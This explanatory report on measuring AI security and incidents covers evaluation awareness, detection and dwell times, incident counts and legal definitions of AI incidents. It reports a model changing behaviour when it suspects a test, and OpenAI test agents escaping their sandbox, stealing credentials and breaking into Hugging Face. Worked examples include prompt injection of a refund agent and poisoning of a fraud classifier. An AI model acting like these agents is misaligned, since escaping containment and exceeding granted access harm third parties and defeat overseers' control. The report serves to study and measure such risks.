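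A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases in one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read the model's internal state. The audit found that in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, such awareness appeared to shape a choice the model made, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect on behaviour. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate real attackers would achieve.

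### Can a test show that a system is secure?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can show that a system is secure. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but a period without one could mean either that the system is secure or that the successful attack has not happened yet. The second explanation can never be ruled out, because "secure" refers to an open-ended future. Herley mentions using a six-character lowercase password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, which proves neither that the password is safe nor that the usual advice against it is wrong.

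A successful attack shows that an agent is insecure, but no observation can show that an agent is secure. This affects which claims about defences can be refuted. One undue refund that gets past the agent's rule check refutes the claim that the check is sufficient to prevent undue refunds. The claim that an input filter is necessary for security can't be refuted, because that would require showing that an agent without a filter is secure. New attacks can therefore justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one, so useless measures accumulate.

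Weakening "necessary" to "improves security" does not solve the problem. If companies with and without a filter suffer equal losses, a supporter of filters can still argue that the filter is a backup that matters only when the main defence fails, that attackers currently prefer an easier route, or that the attack is too rare for a difference to show up without data on millions of users. Any of these explanations may be true, but a supporter who accepts no result as evidence against the filter has made an untestable claim.

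A formal proof has the same difficulty because it rests on assumptions about attackers. If the assumptions underestimate what attackers can do, a successful attack will eventually reveal the error, but no observation will reveal an overestimate, so the company will keep paying for protection it does not need.

Herley partly supplies the best reply. A claim becomes testable when it states the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. The conditions have to be specific. If a claim includes a phrase like "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", anyone can dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the attacker was not motivated enough. The retailer might claim that six experienced testers, with ordinary customer accounts and 40 hours each, will not obtain an undue refund from the version of the agent now in use. Four of the six testers in the example above would have refuted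 that claim within 14 hours.

Attack tests can also give a company evidence for removing a defence, which its record of real attacks cannot. The retailer can run the same attacks with and without the phrase filter. If thousands of varied attempts succeed equally often either way, the filter has no noticeable effect on attackers of that kind, and anyone who wants to keep it has to name a different kind of attacker that it would stop. Anthropic made the same kind of comparison with its probes. The probes clearly made a difference in the coding tests. In the computer-use test, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded with the probes and two without, which is too few to show whether the probes help.

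Nasr and colleagues used experiments to reach much the same conclusion as Herley about unbounded claims of security. They think evaluators can do no more than try as hard as possible to break a defence and fail. A failed attempt is still informative, because it makes high success rates unlikely for the attackers and the version tested. The retailer cannot find out whether next year's fraud ring will resemble those attackers by running more tests on its agent, because that is a judgement about criminals.

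## Time to detect and respond to incidents

Some attack will eventually work, however well the retailer tests its agent and classifier. The damage will depend partly on how long people take to notice the attack and stop it. Security teams measure this as durations between events. The table gives a timeline for a hypothetical poisoning of the fraud classifier.

| Event | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
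| Intrusion | 3 April | An attacker gets write access to the training data |
| First evidence | 5 April | The change record shows an unfamiliar account relabelling 300 orders, but nobody looks |
| Start of impact | 15 April | A retrained classifier goes live and starts approving the ring's orders |
| Alert | 6 May | A monitor reports an unusual rise in payment disputes |
| Confirmation | 8 May | An analyst establishes that somebody altered the data |
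| Containment | 9 May | Engineers block the account and roll back to the March version |
| Recovery | 20 May | A classifier retrained on clean records goes live |

Dwell time runs from the intrusion to its discovery. It is 33 days if the alert counts as the discovery and 35 days if the confirmation does. Time to detect has no settled starting point. Many security teams start it at the intrusion, which makes it the same as dwell time. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by engineers who keep large online services running, starts it when the impact begins and stops it when an operator can see the incident. By that definition, time to detect is 21 days. Time to mitigate runs from detection until the effects stop. It is three days if the alert counts as detection and one day if the confirmation does.

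The retailer could therefore cut its reported time to mitigate by two-thirds just by recording detection at a later step. The time from the start of impact to containment is 24 days whichever step is used, so it is a useful check on the other figures.

The 31-day delay between the first evidence and the alert has no standard name, but it may be the most useful figure. The evidence was in the retailer's records throughout that time, so a better alert rule could have removed nearly all of the delay. The two days before that were undetectable by any rule because no evidence existed yet.

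In a prompt injection attack, most of this timeline passes in seconds. The agent reads an injected instruction and pays a refund, and no intruder remains in the system. If undue refunds are caught only when accounts are reconciled each month, detection takes about 15 days on average, however skilled the analysts are. Weekly reconciliation would reduce that to three or four days. Fast mitigation can prevent further refunds but not the first one.

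Conventional intrusions can also move faster than any human response. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the median time for one criminal group to break in and hand the access to another. It fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. But the second group may wait before doing any damage, so responding quickly to a minor malware alert is still worthwhile.

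### When nobody knows the start date

A real investigation may never establish when an intrusion began, and machine learning makes this more likely. Poisoned records have no effect until the model is next retrained, and the effect may not be visible for months after that. Suppose the ring poisons the training data in April so that the classifier will approve any order that includes a certain gift card, but places no such orders until the November sales. The attack would appear to the retailer to have begun in November. The retailer could trace it to April only if it had kept its record of changes to the training data that long.

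Other attacks have no clear beginning, even in principle. When a ring ages its accounts before using them, the attack could start when the ring opens the accounts, makes its first honest purchase or makes its first fraudulent one. Sidhu and colleagues list defining the start and end of an AI incident among the field's open problems, along with deciding whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. How recurring failures are counted can greatly change an average. If the same injection works on the agent once a day for 40 days, the retailer could record 40 incidents of a few seconds each or one incident of 40 days.

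Harm that affects many people slightly may not be recognized as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the company running a system may be unable to detect such harm and may depend entirely on reports from the people affected. For example, if poisoned data made the classifier reject honest customers in one town, each would see only one declined order.

If the retailer has kept its old classifiers, it can often narrow down an unknown start date by running the ring's orders through each of them. In the example, the version of 15 March rejects the orders and the version of 15 April approves them, which suggests that the attacker altered the data between those dates. With an alert on 6 May, dwell time was between 21 and 52 days, and the retailer should report that range instead of choosing a date. The upper limit is less certain, because an attacker who adds a few records a month may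 have started long before any version behaved differently.

### Mandiant's dwell times

The best-known dwell times come from intrusions that Mandiant investigates for its clients. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, still far below the 146 days that the news site Fixed Intel gives for 2015. The share of victims who first detected the intrusion themselves also rose, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. Outsiders told another 34% of victims, and the attackers told the remaining 14%.

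These changes seem to conflict, because a larger share of internal detections should have lowered the overall median. Victims who detect an intrusion themselves tend to do so sooner. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and 'recovery denial' ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) reports a median of nine days for intrusions detected internally and 25 days for those discovered through external notification.

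One explanation for the rise is that Mandiant saw a different mix of attackers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups it observed in 2025, up from 8%. Their intrusions had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did those of North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Mandiant's report attributes the rise mainly to these two kinds of intrusion. Kutscher, writing for the same firm, says it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defences. If only the mix changed, defenders may be finding each kind of attacker as quickly as before. The published medians are not detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

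The gap between nine and 25 days also does not show that internal teams work faster than outsiders. An intrusion that an outsider reports on day 25 has escaped the victim's own monitoring for 25 days. If internal teams find the conspicuous intrusions early, outsiders will be left to report the well-hidden ones.

A median can also change for reasons unrelated to how fast people work. The table shows invented dwell times for the intrusions that a group of companies discovered in one year, followed by three versions of the next year.

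| Year | Dwell times in days | Median |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 40, 90 | 11 |
| Attackers hide better | 3, 7, 11, 15, 20, 25, 36, 72, 160 | 20 |
| Defenders also find four old intrusions | 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 40, 90, 150, 200, 300, 400 | 20 |
| Four extortionists also announce themselves | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 20, 40, 90 | 6 |

The median rises to 20 days both when security gets worse and when defenders succeed in clearing out old intruders. It falls to six when more criminals demand money, even though no defender has become quicker. In practice, attackers announced themselves in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, so some of the long fall from 146 days may reflect the growth of extortion as well as better monitoring.

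### Intrusions that nobody has found

Such a table includes only intrusions that somebody discovered. An intruder who got in during 2025 and is still there undetected in December 2026 has not yet affected any published figure. This is censoring again, but it is harder to correct than with software flaws. The Kaplan–Meier method can account for unfixed flaws because they have open tickets, but undiscovered intrusions are missing from the data, so no statistical method can include them without some assumption about how many exist.

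New systems look especially good as a result. If the retailer launched its agent in June, the longest dwell time it can report in December is about six months. Its figures may get worse over the following years simply because it has had time to find old intrusions.

Grouping intrusions by the date they began, instead of the date they were discovered, makes this effect visible. Suppose that by June the retailer has found six intrusions that began between January and March, each within 60 days of its start. By the following spring it has found two more from the same months, each after about 300 days. The share found within 60 days drops from 100% to 75%, and the retailer should correct the earlier figure.

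Planted tests avoid the problem because the team knows every start date. Mandiant recommends that companies have red teams imitate current attack methods and measure how long staff take to detect and respond. For example, the retailer's testers could make 20 unauthorised changes to marked records that the retraining process ignores. If analysts find eight within a week, four more within 30 days and no others by day 60, 40% of the changes were still undetected after 30 days. The median time to detect is between one week and 30 days. As with recall, the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers planted.

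### How many incidents it takes to see an improvement

Even with correct dates for every incident, a company may be unable to tell whether it is getting faster at resolving them. Štěpán Davidovič tested this by simulation in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, using the durations of service failures at three companies. The companies had 173, 103 and 609 incidents in 2019, according to *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022). Davidovič repeatedly drew two random samples of incidents, shortened every incident in one sample by 10%, and compared the mean durations.

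Incidents were shortened in every run, but the shortened incidents often had a longer mean duration than the unshortened ones. This happened in 38% of runs for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, according to the passage that Benninghoff (2024) quotes in *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates*. In those runs, a manager who judged a new tool by mean duration would have concluded that it made things worse. Mean duration can also fall when nothing has improved.

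Mean incident duration is noisy mostly because a few incidents last very long. John Benninghoff, who analyses reliability and security data, fitted a distribution to the second company's incident durations. Half of its incidents last less than 70 minutes, but 5% last more than nine hours. The distribution has a mean of 153 minutes and a standard deviation of 297. For two groups of 100 incidents each, the difference between the means has a standard error of about 40 minutes, while a 10% improvement would lower the mean by only 15.

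Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, agrees that companies should stop using the mean but argues that they should keep measuring durations. The simulation in the paper takes the logarithm of each duration, which reduces the influence of the longest incidents, and compares the averages of the logarithms. Converting these averages back into minutes gives geometric means. The simulation counts an improvement as detected only if it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

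| Real cut in duration | Incidents on each side | Runs that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

A standard formula gives nearly the same answers. For a 95% chance of detecting a cut, the number of incidents needed on each side is about

n = 2 × (3.6σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms (1.25 here) and δ is −ln(1 − cut). This gives about 3,650 incidents for a 10% cut and 84 for a 50% cut. If the retailer has 20 incidents a year and compares one year with the next, it can reliably detect only a cut of about three-quarters.

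Davidovič's 38% is how often the mean moved in the wrong direction, while Benninghoff's 9% is how often the data gave good evidence of an improvement. Both results imply that an ordinary company can't detect a 10% improvement in its own incident durations. They differ on larger changes. Davidovič's report suggests that durations become informative only with a cut of about 80%, while Benninghoff finds that 50% is enough with two years of data. Even then, the size of the improvement is uncertain, because in half of Benninghoff's runs with a true cut of 50%, the measured cut was outside the range of 44% to 55%.

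Benninghoff also recommends pooling data. Eighty companies that each have 100 incidents a year could together detect a 10% difference between two groups of 40 within a year, whereas a single company would need 80 years. The comparison of mean mitigation times at Microsoft covered hundreds of thousands of incidents, so chance is not the main worry there either.

The simulation assumes that the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve. In a public database of software failures, for which Nash was the lead researcher, this was true of some organisations but not others. Benninghoff suspects that the data from the exceptions mixed different kinds of incident. The retailer would do the same if it averaged injected refunds, which are over in seconds, with poisonings, which last for weeks, so it should analyse them separately. The simulation also holds the number of incidents constant. In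 practice, a control that prevents the short, easy incidents will raise the average duration.

Nash would go further and give duration much less weight, because two incidents of equal length can differ greatly in how much they surprised the engineers and how risky the repairs were. Nash suggests recording how many people, teams and tools each incident involved, and studying near misses. This is good advice for learning from incidents, but it is less useful to a board that wants to know whether a fraud ring had three hours or three weeks to place its orders.

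### Medians, percentiles and survival curves

The median is easier to explain than the geometric mean, but it doesn't reflect how long the slowest half of incidents take. A team that handles its easy incidents quickly and neglects the rest can report an excellent median. The median is also noisier. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, detecting the same change takes about 57% more incidents with the median than with the geometric mean.

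High percentiles describe the slow cases. If the 90th percentile of time to mitigate is six days, one incident in ten takes longer. But with 20 incidents a year, this figure depends almost entirely on the two or three longest, and one bad week can double it. Davidovič found that small improvements were still hard to detect with either the median or the 95th percentile.

A survival curve, which is what the Kaplan–Meier method estimates, shows the whole distribution by giving the share of incidents still uncontained after each length of time. Suppose the retailer starts sending serious alerts straight to the on-call engineer's phone, and has 20 incidents in the year before the change and 20 in the year after:

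| Time since detection | Still uncontained, year before | Still uncontained, year after |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 70% | 30% |
| One day | 25% | 25% |
| One week | 10% | 10% |

The phone alerts helped with incidents that needed only a quick reaction. They did not speed up the slowest quarter, which probably needed something else, such as a clean copy of the training data. The median would have shown only the improvement, while the 90th percentile would have shown no change. Having few incidents limits all of these measures, so a difference of one or two incidents between the curves would mean very little.

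### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these durations depend on the choice of dates. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed at about that time |
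|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote a first unexpected file to an internal server that supplies software packages | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through that server | An internal OpenAI team saw instances of disallowed access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights on the server and scanned the network | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
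| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI's responders found the compromise and took the server offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt server | Nobody, as far as the report shows |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert |

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. Its time to detect could be one day (26 to 27 June), 11 days (8 to 19 July) or 91 days (20 April to 20 July), depending on which start and end dates are used. The one-day figure counts an alert as detection, although the responders who investigated it did not recognise how serious the activity was. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

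Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week" with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The company did not yet know who was responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday, in the week before the disclosure. Both accounts could be right if a monitor flagged the attack over the weekend and staff responded on Monday. This is a guess, though Hugging Face did afterwards change its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

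OpenAI (2026) said in a July statement that its security team discovered the anomalous activity internally, but the August report shows that the alert of 19 July concerned the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's disclosure had already been public for three days when the alert came. Responders connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

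The incident's start date is debatable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack from 9 July, based on Hugging Face's account, while OpenAI's report starts the relevant events on 8 July. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected the duration it had first published. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face on 26 May was connected to the July intrusion. But it also says the agents that set up the July message board, where agents shared stolen credentials, had trained while an earlier board and unintended internet access existed. If they learned the behaviour then, the incident began in training, weeks before anyone at Hugging Face could have seen it.

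Outside reviewers have checked only part of this timeline. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. The accounts of the June alert and the response on 19 and 20 July therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

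## Incident counts and losses

The July 2026 attacks by OpenAI's agents could go into a yearly tally as one incident or two, because OpenAI treats the attack on its own infrastructure as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. Boards often see such tallies, and a lower number looks like better security. But the number of incidents a company records is the product of four quantities:

recorded incidents = attempts × P(success) × P(detection) × P(recording).

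Each probability applies only to events that passed the previous stage. P(detection), for example, is the share of successful attacks that a person or system notices.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on the retailer in each of two quarters, and staff record every incident they detect. The detection rate starts at 40%, close to the 39% worked out earlier for the retailer's monitors.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
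|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 4% |
| Real compromises | 50 | 40 |
| Share detected | 40% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 24 |

Prevention and detection both improved, and the incident count rose by 20%. A board that wants the count to fall would conclude that the team performed badly that quarter.

The count also depends on recording, because a detected event enters it only if somebody opens an incident. If supervisors started writing off undue refunds under $50 as goodwill, and half of the 24 were that small, the second quarter's count would be 12. That would look like a large improvement, for a reason unrelated to attackers or defences.

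The retailer can partly correct the counts by dividing each one by a detection rate estimated from planted tests. This gives 50 compromises (20/0.4) for the earlier quarter and 40 (24/0.6) for the later one. But chance affects which compromises the monitors catch, so the estimated fall of 10 would have a standard error of about 10 even if the retailer knew both detection rates exactly. If the later quarter's rate were really 50%, its estimate would be 48, and the estimated fall would be only 2.

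### Choosing a denominator

A count can also rise because there is more to attack. Eric Jardine's paper *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (2015) proposes dividing cybercrime by the size of the internet, as criminologists divide murders by population. The security researcher Dan Geer discusses this argument in *The Denominator*, a 2015 column for the computing association USENIX, and estimates that the network grows by 35% a year. If attacks grew by 25% a year, their number would rise every year, while the number of attacks relative to the network's size would fall by about 7% a year.

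Geer agrees that raw counts mislead but doubts that a new denominator is enough. The ideal denominator would be the number of things that could have gone wrong, but computer systems are too interdependent for anyone to count those. The risk of a rare catastrophe can also grow while the rate of ordinary incidents falls. Geer quotes the writer Nassim Taleb's remark that exploding less often than ordinary shells does not make nuclear bombs safer.

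The retailer can choose among several denominators. Suppose the agent has 100,000 conversations and receives 1,000 injection attempts one year, then has 300,000 conversations and receives 2,000 attempts the next.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue refunds | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Per 100,000 conversations | 10 | 5 | −50% |
| Per 1,000 injection attempts | 10 | 7.5 | −25% |

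The finance department needs the count, since the retailer pays for 15 refunds however many honest customers it has. The rate per conversation fell mainly because there were more honest customers, which doesn't make attacks any harder. The rate per attempt comes closest to measuring how strong the defences are, but the retailer can count only the attempts it detects. If its monitors detected more of the failed injections, this rate would fall even if the agent were just as easy to fool.

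### What a quiet quarter shows

Suppose the retailer records no incidents in a quarter. If incidents occur independently and the retailer detects an average of λ per quarter, the chance of detecting none in a quarter is e^(−λ). It is 5% when λ is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the average is about three detected incidents per quarter. At 40% detection, the bound is 7.5 real incidents per quarter, or 30 a year. If staff also recorded only half of the incidents they detected, the bound would be 15 real incidents per quarter.

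A quiet year is better evidence than a quiet quarter, because it lowers the bound from 30 real incidents a year to 7.5. The calculation assumes that detection kept working. A broken log feed also produces a quarter with no recorded incidents, so the retailer should plant a few test events in any quiet period. If none of them raises an alert, the count of zero is not evidence that incidents were rare.

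Incidents may also come in campaigns. If one fraud ring causes ten incidents whenever it attacks, the bound of three applies to campaigns. The retailer could then average up to 30 detected incidents per quarter and still have had a quarter with none.

Geer uses the Nimda virus of September 2001 to show that a quiet period can be misleading. Nimda spread in five ways and left a back door on infected machines. An older virus, E911, made modems dial the US emergency number repeatedly. Geer thinks that anyone who had sent E911 through Nimda's back door could have shut down emergency lines across the country, and that only luck prevented it. Geer concludes that a day without a major attack does not make the next attack less likely, only more surprising. That goes too far for frequent events, because a long quiet period does rule out high rates. But for an event expected once in 20 years, a quiet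 year is almost no evidence of a lower rate, since 95% of years would be quiet at that rate.

### Breach counts before and after an improvement

Companies often compare the number of breaches before and after they buy a new control. Benninghoff simulated this comparison for a firm that averages 0.347 breaches a year (about one every three years), roughly the rate an industry study found for the largest firms. The simulated control reduces the true rate by 25%. The table shows how often the number of breaches fell, rose or stayed the same.

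| Years compared on each side | Fewer breaches | More breaches | Same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.7% | 28.8% | 23.5% |
| 10 | 55.9% | 28.5% | 15.6% |
| 50 | 75.8% | 19.0% | 5.3% |
| 250 | 95.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

Over five years, the firm would expect 1.7 breaches without the control and 1.3 with it, so one extra breach by chance can reverse the comparison. Some of the simulation's assumptions make a reduction easier to detect than it would be in practice. It counts any reduction as an improvement, and it assumes that the firm notices every breach and that attackers behave the same way for the whole period. Benninghoff concludes that only data from many firms can show whether a control reduces breaches.

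The problem affects only the retailer's counts of rare events. To have a 95% chance of finding a 25% cut in incidents statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a company needs about 360 incidents in the period before the change. With 1,000 disputed payments a month, the retailer might detect such a cut within a few months, even though fraud comes in clusters. With one theft a year from the agent, it would need more than 300 years of data both before and after the change.

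### Estimating incidents that nobody recorded

The method used earlier to estimate missing systems also works for missing incidents. Suppose the retailer's monitors find 40 cases in a year in which the agent gave customers seriously wrong information. Customers report 30 cases, 12 of which the monitors also found. If the two sources are independent, the monitors found about 12/30, or 40%, of all cases, so the total is about 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 different cases, so about 42 went unrecorded. Because only 12 cases are on both lists, the 95% interval for the total is wide, roughly 75 to 145.

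The sources are rarely independent, and the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Some cases are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose there were really 200 cases, of which 40 were conspicuous:

| | Cases | Found by monitors | Reported by customers | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Subtle | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

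The lists would look the same, and the estimate of 100 would be half the true total. Analysing the two groups separately would give the right total only if the retailer could tell which cases were conspicuous.

The estimate is too high when detection by one source prevents detection by the other. If engineers correct a wrong answer soon after an alert, fewer customers will notice it. Suppose there were only 70 cases and monitors found 40 of them. If customers reported 12 of those 40 and 18 of the other 30, the lists would again contain 40 and 30 cases with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100.

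Matching is another source of error, because customers describe what went wrong in their own words and staff have to decide whether a complaint and an alert concern the same conversation. If they missed three of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 133. The method also can't count cases that neither source could ever find. Customers have no reason to complain about undue refunds, so to estimate those, the retailer would have to compare its monitors with the monthly reconciliation of accounts instead of with complaints.

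A company can make this estimate only if it keeps every report of an incident, including those that come after the first. Chen and colleagues' Microsoft figures list each incident under either people or monitors. They don't show how many incidents both detected, so nobody can use them to estimate how many both missed.

### What counts as an AI incident

Before counting AI incidents, a company has to decide which events qualify. Sidhu and colleagues compare several definitions:

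- The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires an AI system to have led, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
- The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated.
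- The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
- California's SB 53 covers only frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Its "critical safety incidents" are mostly cases of death, injury or catastrophic harm. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.
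- New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The next table applies these definitions to four events. Some entries are debatable, particularly whether the $80 loss counts as harm to property under the OECD's definition.

| Event | OECD | AI Incident Database | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
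| An injected instruction makes the agent pay out $80 | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| The refund check blocks the same payment | No | Probably | No | No |
| A hiring model illegally rejects applicants because of their sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer and greatly increases catastrophic risk, but harms nobody | No | Probably | No | Yes |

No two columns are the same, so a trend in "AI incidents" is hard to interpret unless the definition is stated and has not changed.

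The definitions differ most on near misses. The OECD and the EU AI Act leave them out, the AI Incident Database includes them, and the two state laws include only the case of a deceptive model. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while no widely adopted system does so for AI.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than losses. If the refund check blocks 38 undue refunds in a quarter and misses two, the retailer has enough cases in the 38 to see which wordings attackers use and which part of the order form they exploit. The number of near misses is an ambiguous measure of security, however. A rise to 57 could mean that attackers tried more often, that the supplier's latest model is easier to fool, or that the retailer has started logging blocked refunds it used to ignore.

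### Reporting duties in December 2026

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must tell national authorities about serious incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for anything else. The text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* requires providers to report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An incident that nobody traces to the model would therefore be missing from the official count.

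In July 2026, the EU postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in products that EU safety law already covers. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. It does not delay Article 73, so the reporting duty seems to be in force already but to cover almost no systems yet.

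Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The postponement left the rules for these models unchanged, as the National Law Review notes.

In the United States, California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws would require the retailer to report an undue refund, so its incident count will depend on the definition it adopts.

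Even companies with a clear reporting duty can be unsure whether an event qualifies. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU code of practice sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the event does not clearly fit either category. OpenAI did send the European Commission an incident report, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

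OpenAI may not have had to file that report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, observes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account describes a breach of fundamental rights. Under the code, companies are to consider near misses when they reassess risks, but the reporting commitment covers serious incidents. Hennis writes for a firm that sells compliance training, and the Commission has not said which provision OpenAI filed under. If Hennis is right, a company less willing to report could have had the same event and reported nothing, and a tally of official reports would then make the more open company look less safe.

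### Public databases and a company's own risk

A company cannot reliably estimate its risk from public databases of AI incidents alone, because the databases do not record how many systems are in use or how many incidents never became public. Suppose a database lists ten cases in which a customer-service agent paid out money it should not have. That is one case per 1,000 agents if companies run 10,000 such agents, but one per 100,000 if they run a million. The true number of cases may also be higher than ten, since companies have little reason to disclose that their agent can be talked into paying refunds.

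The way databases collect cases also affects the totals. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor finds incidents through reputable news media, and that the AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard of contributors. Press attention or a few enthusiastic contributors can therefore raise the count. Official reports will not necessarily solve this. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about draft guidance on Article 73, lists the article's aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust, but does not include measuring how often AI systems fail.

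It is hard to draw conclusions from public records, even for ordinary data breaches. Between 2003 and 2018, every US state passed a law requiring companies to notify people affected by a breach. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, used the staggered dates of these laws to estimate their effect on breaches recorded from 2005 to 2019 by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. They found no significant change in the number or size of breaches, and concluded that the laws had failed to reduce them.

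However, a notification law should also increase the share of breaches that become public. If real breaches fell by 20% and the share made public rose by 25%, the public count would not change, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Comparing states does not remove this problem, since the law itself changes what people report. Vaaler and Greenwood's evidence on identity theft and fraud, which uses US Federal Trade Commission figures, is therefore important. They found that the scale of identity theft fell significantly from 2005 to 2010 but did not change significantly over the full period. This supports their conclusion, although people who receive a breach notice may also be more likely to report identity theft.

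Even a perfect national rate would be an average over companies with different controls. An agent that can refund $100 after a separate check has a different risk from one that can empty an account. A database is more useful to the retailer as a source of ideas for attack tests, because even one well-described case shows that an attack is possible.

### Why average losses mislead

An incident count gives equal weight to an $80 refund and a stolen customer database. Adding up the losses in dollars avoids this, but a few extreme events then dominate the total. Suppose 99 incidents cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million. The mean is $10,990, about 11 times the cost of a typical incident, and the large incident accounts for 91% of the total. In a year without such an incident, the mean would be $1,000.

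A power law is a common model for losses of this kind:

P(loss > x) = (x₀/x)^α for x above x₀,

where x₀ is the smallest loss and α determines how quickly large losses become rare. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if it is above 2. Geer believes that cyberspace is in the range between, where the mean exists but the variance does not, though the column offers no loss data to support this. A real company cannot lose an infinite amount, so the variance of its losses is finite, but it may still be too large for averages to be reliable.

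If x₀ is $1,000 and α is 1.2, the median loss is about $1,800 and the mean is $6,000. The costliest 1% of incidents account for 46% of all losses in the long run. A company with 20 incidents a year has an 82% chance of having none of these in a given year. In most years its average loss will be well below the long-run mean, so its security budget may be too low.

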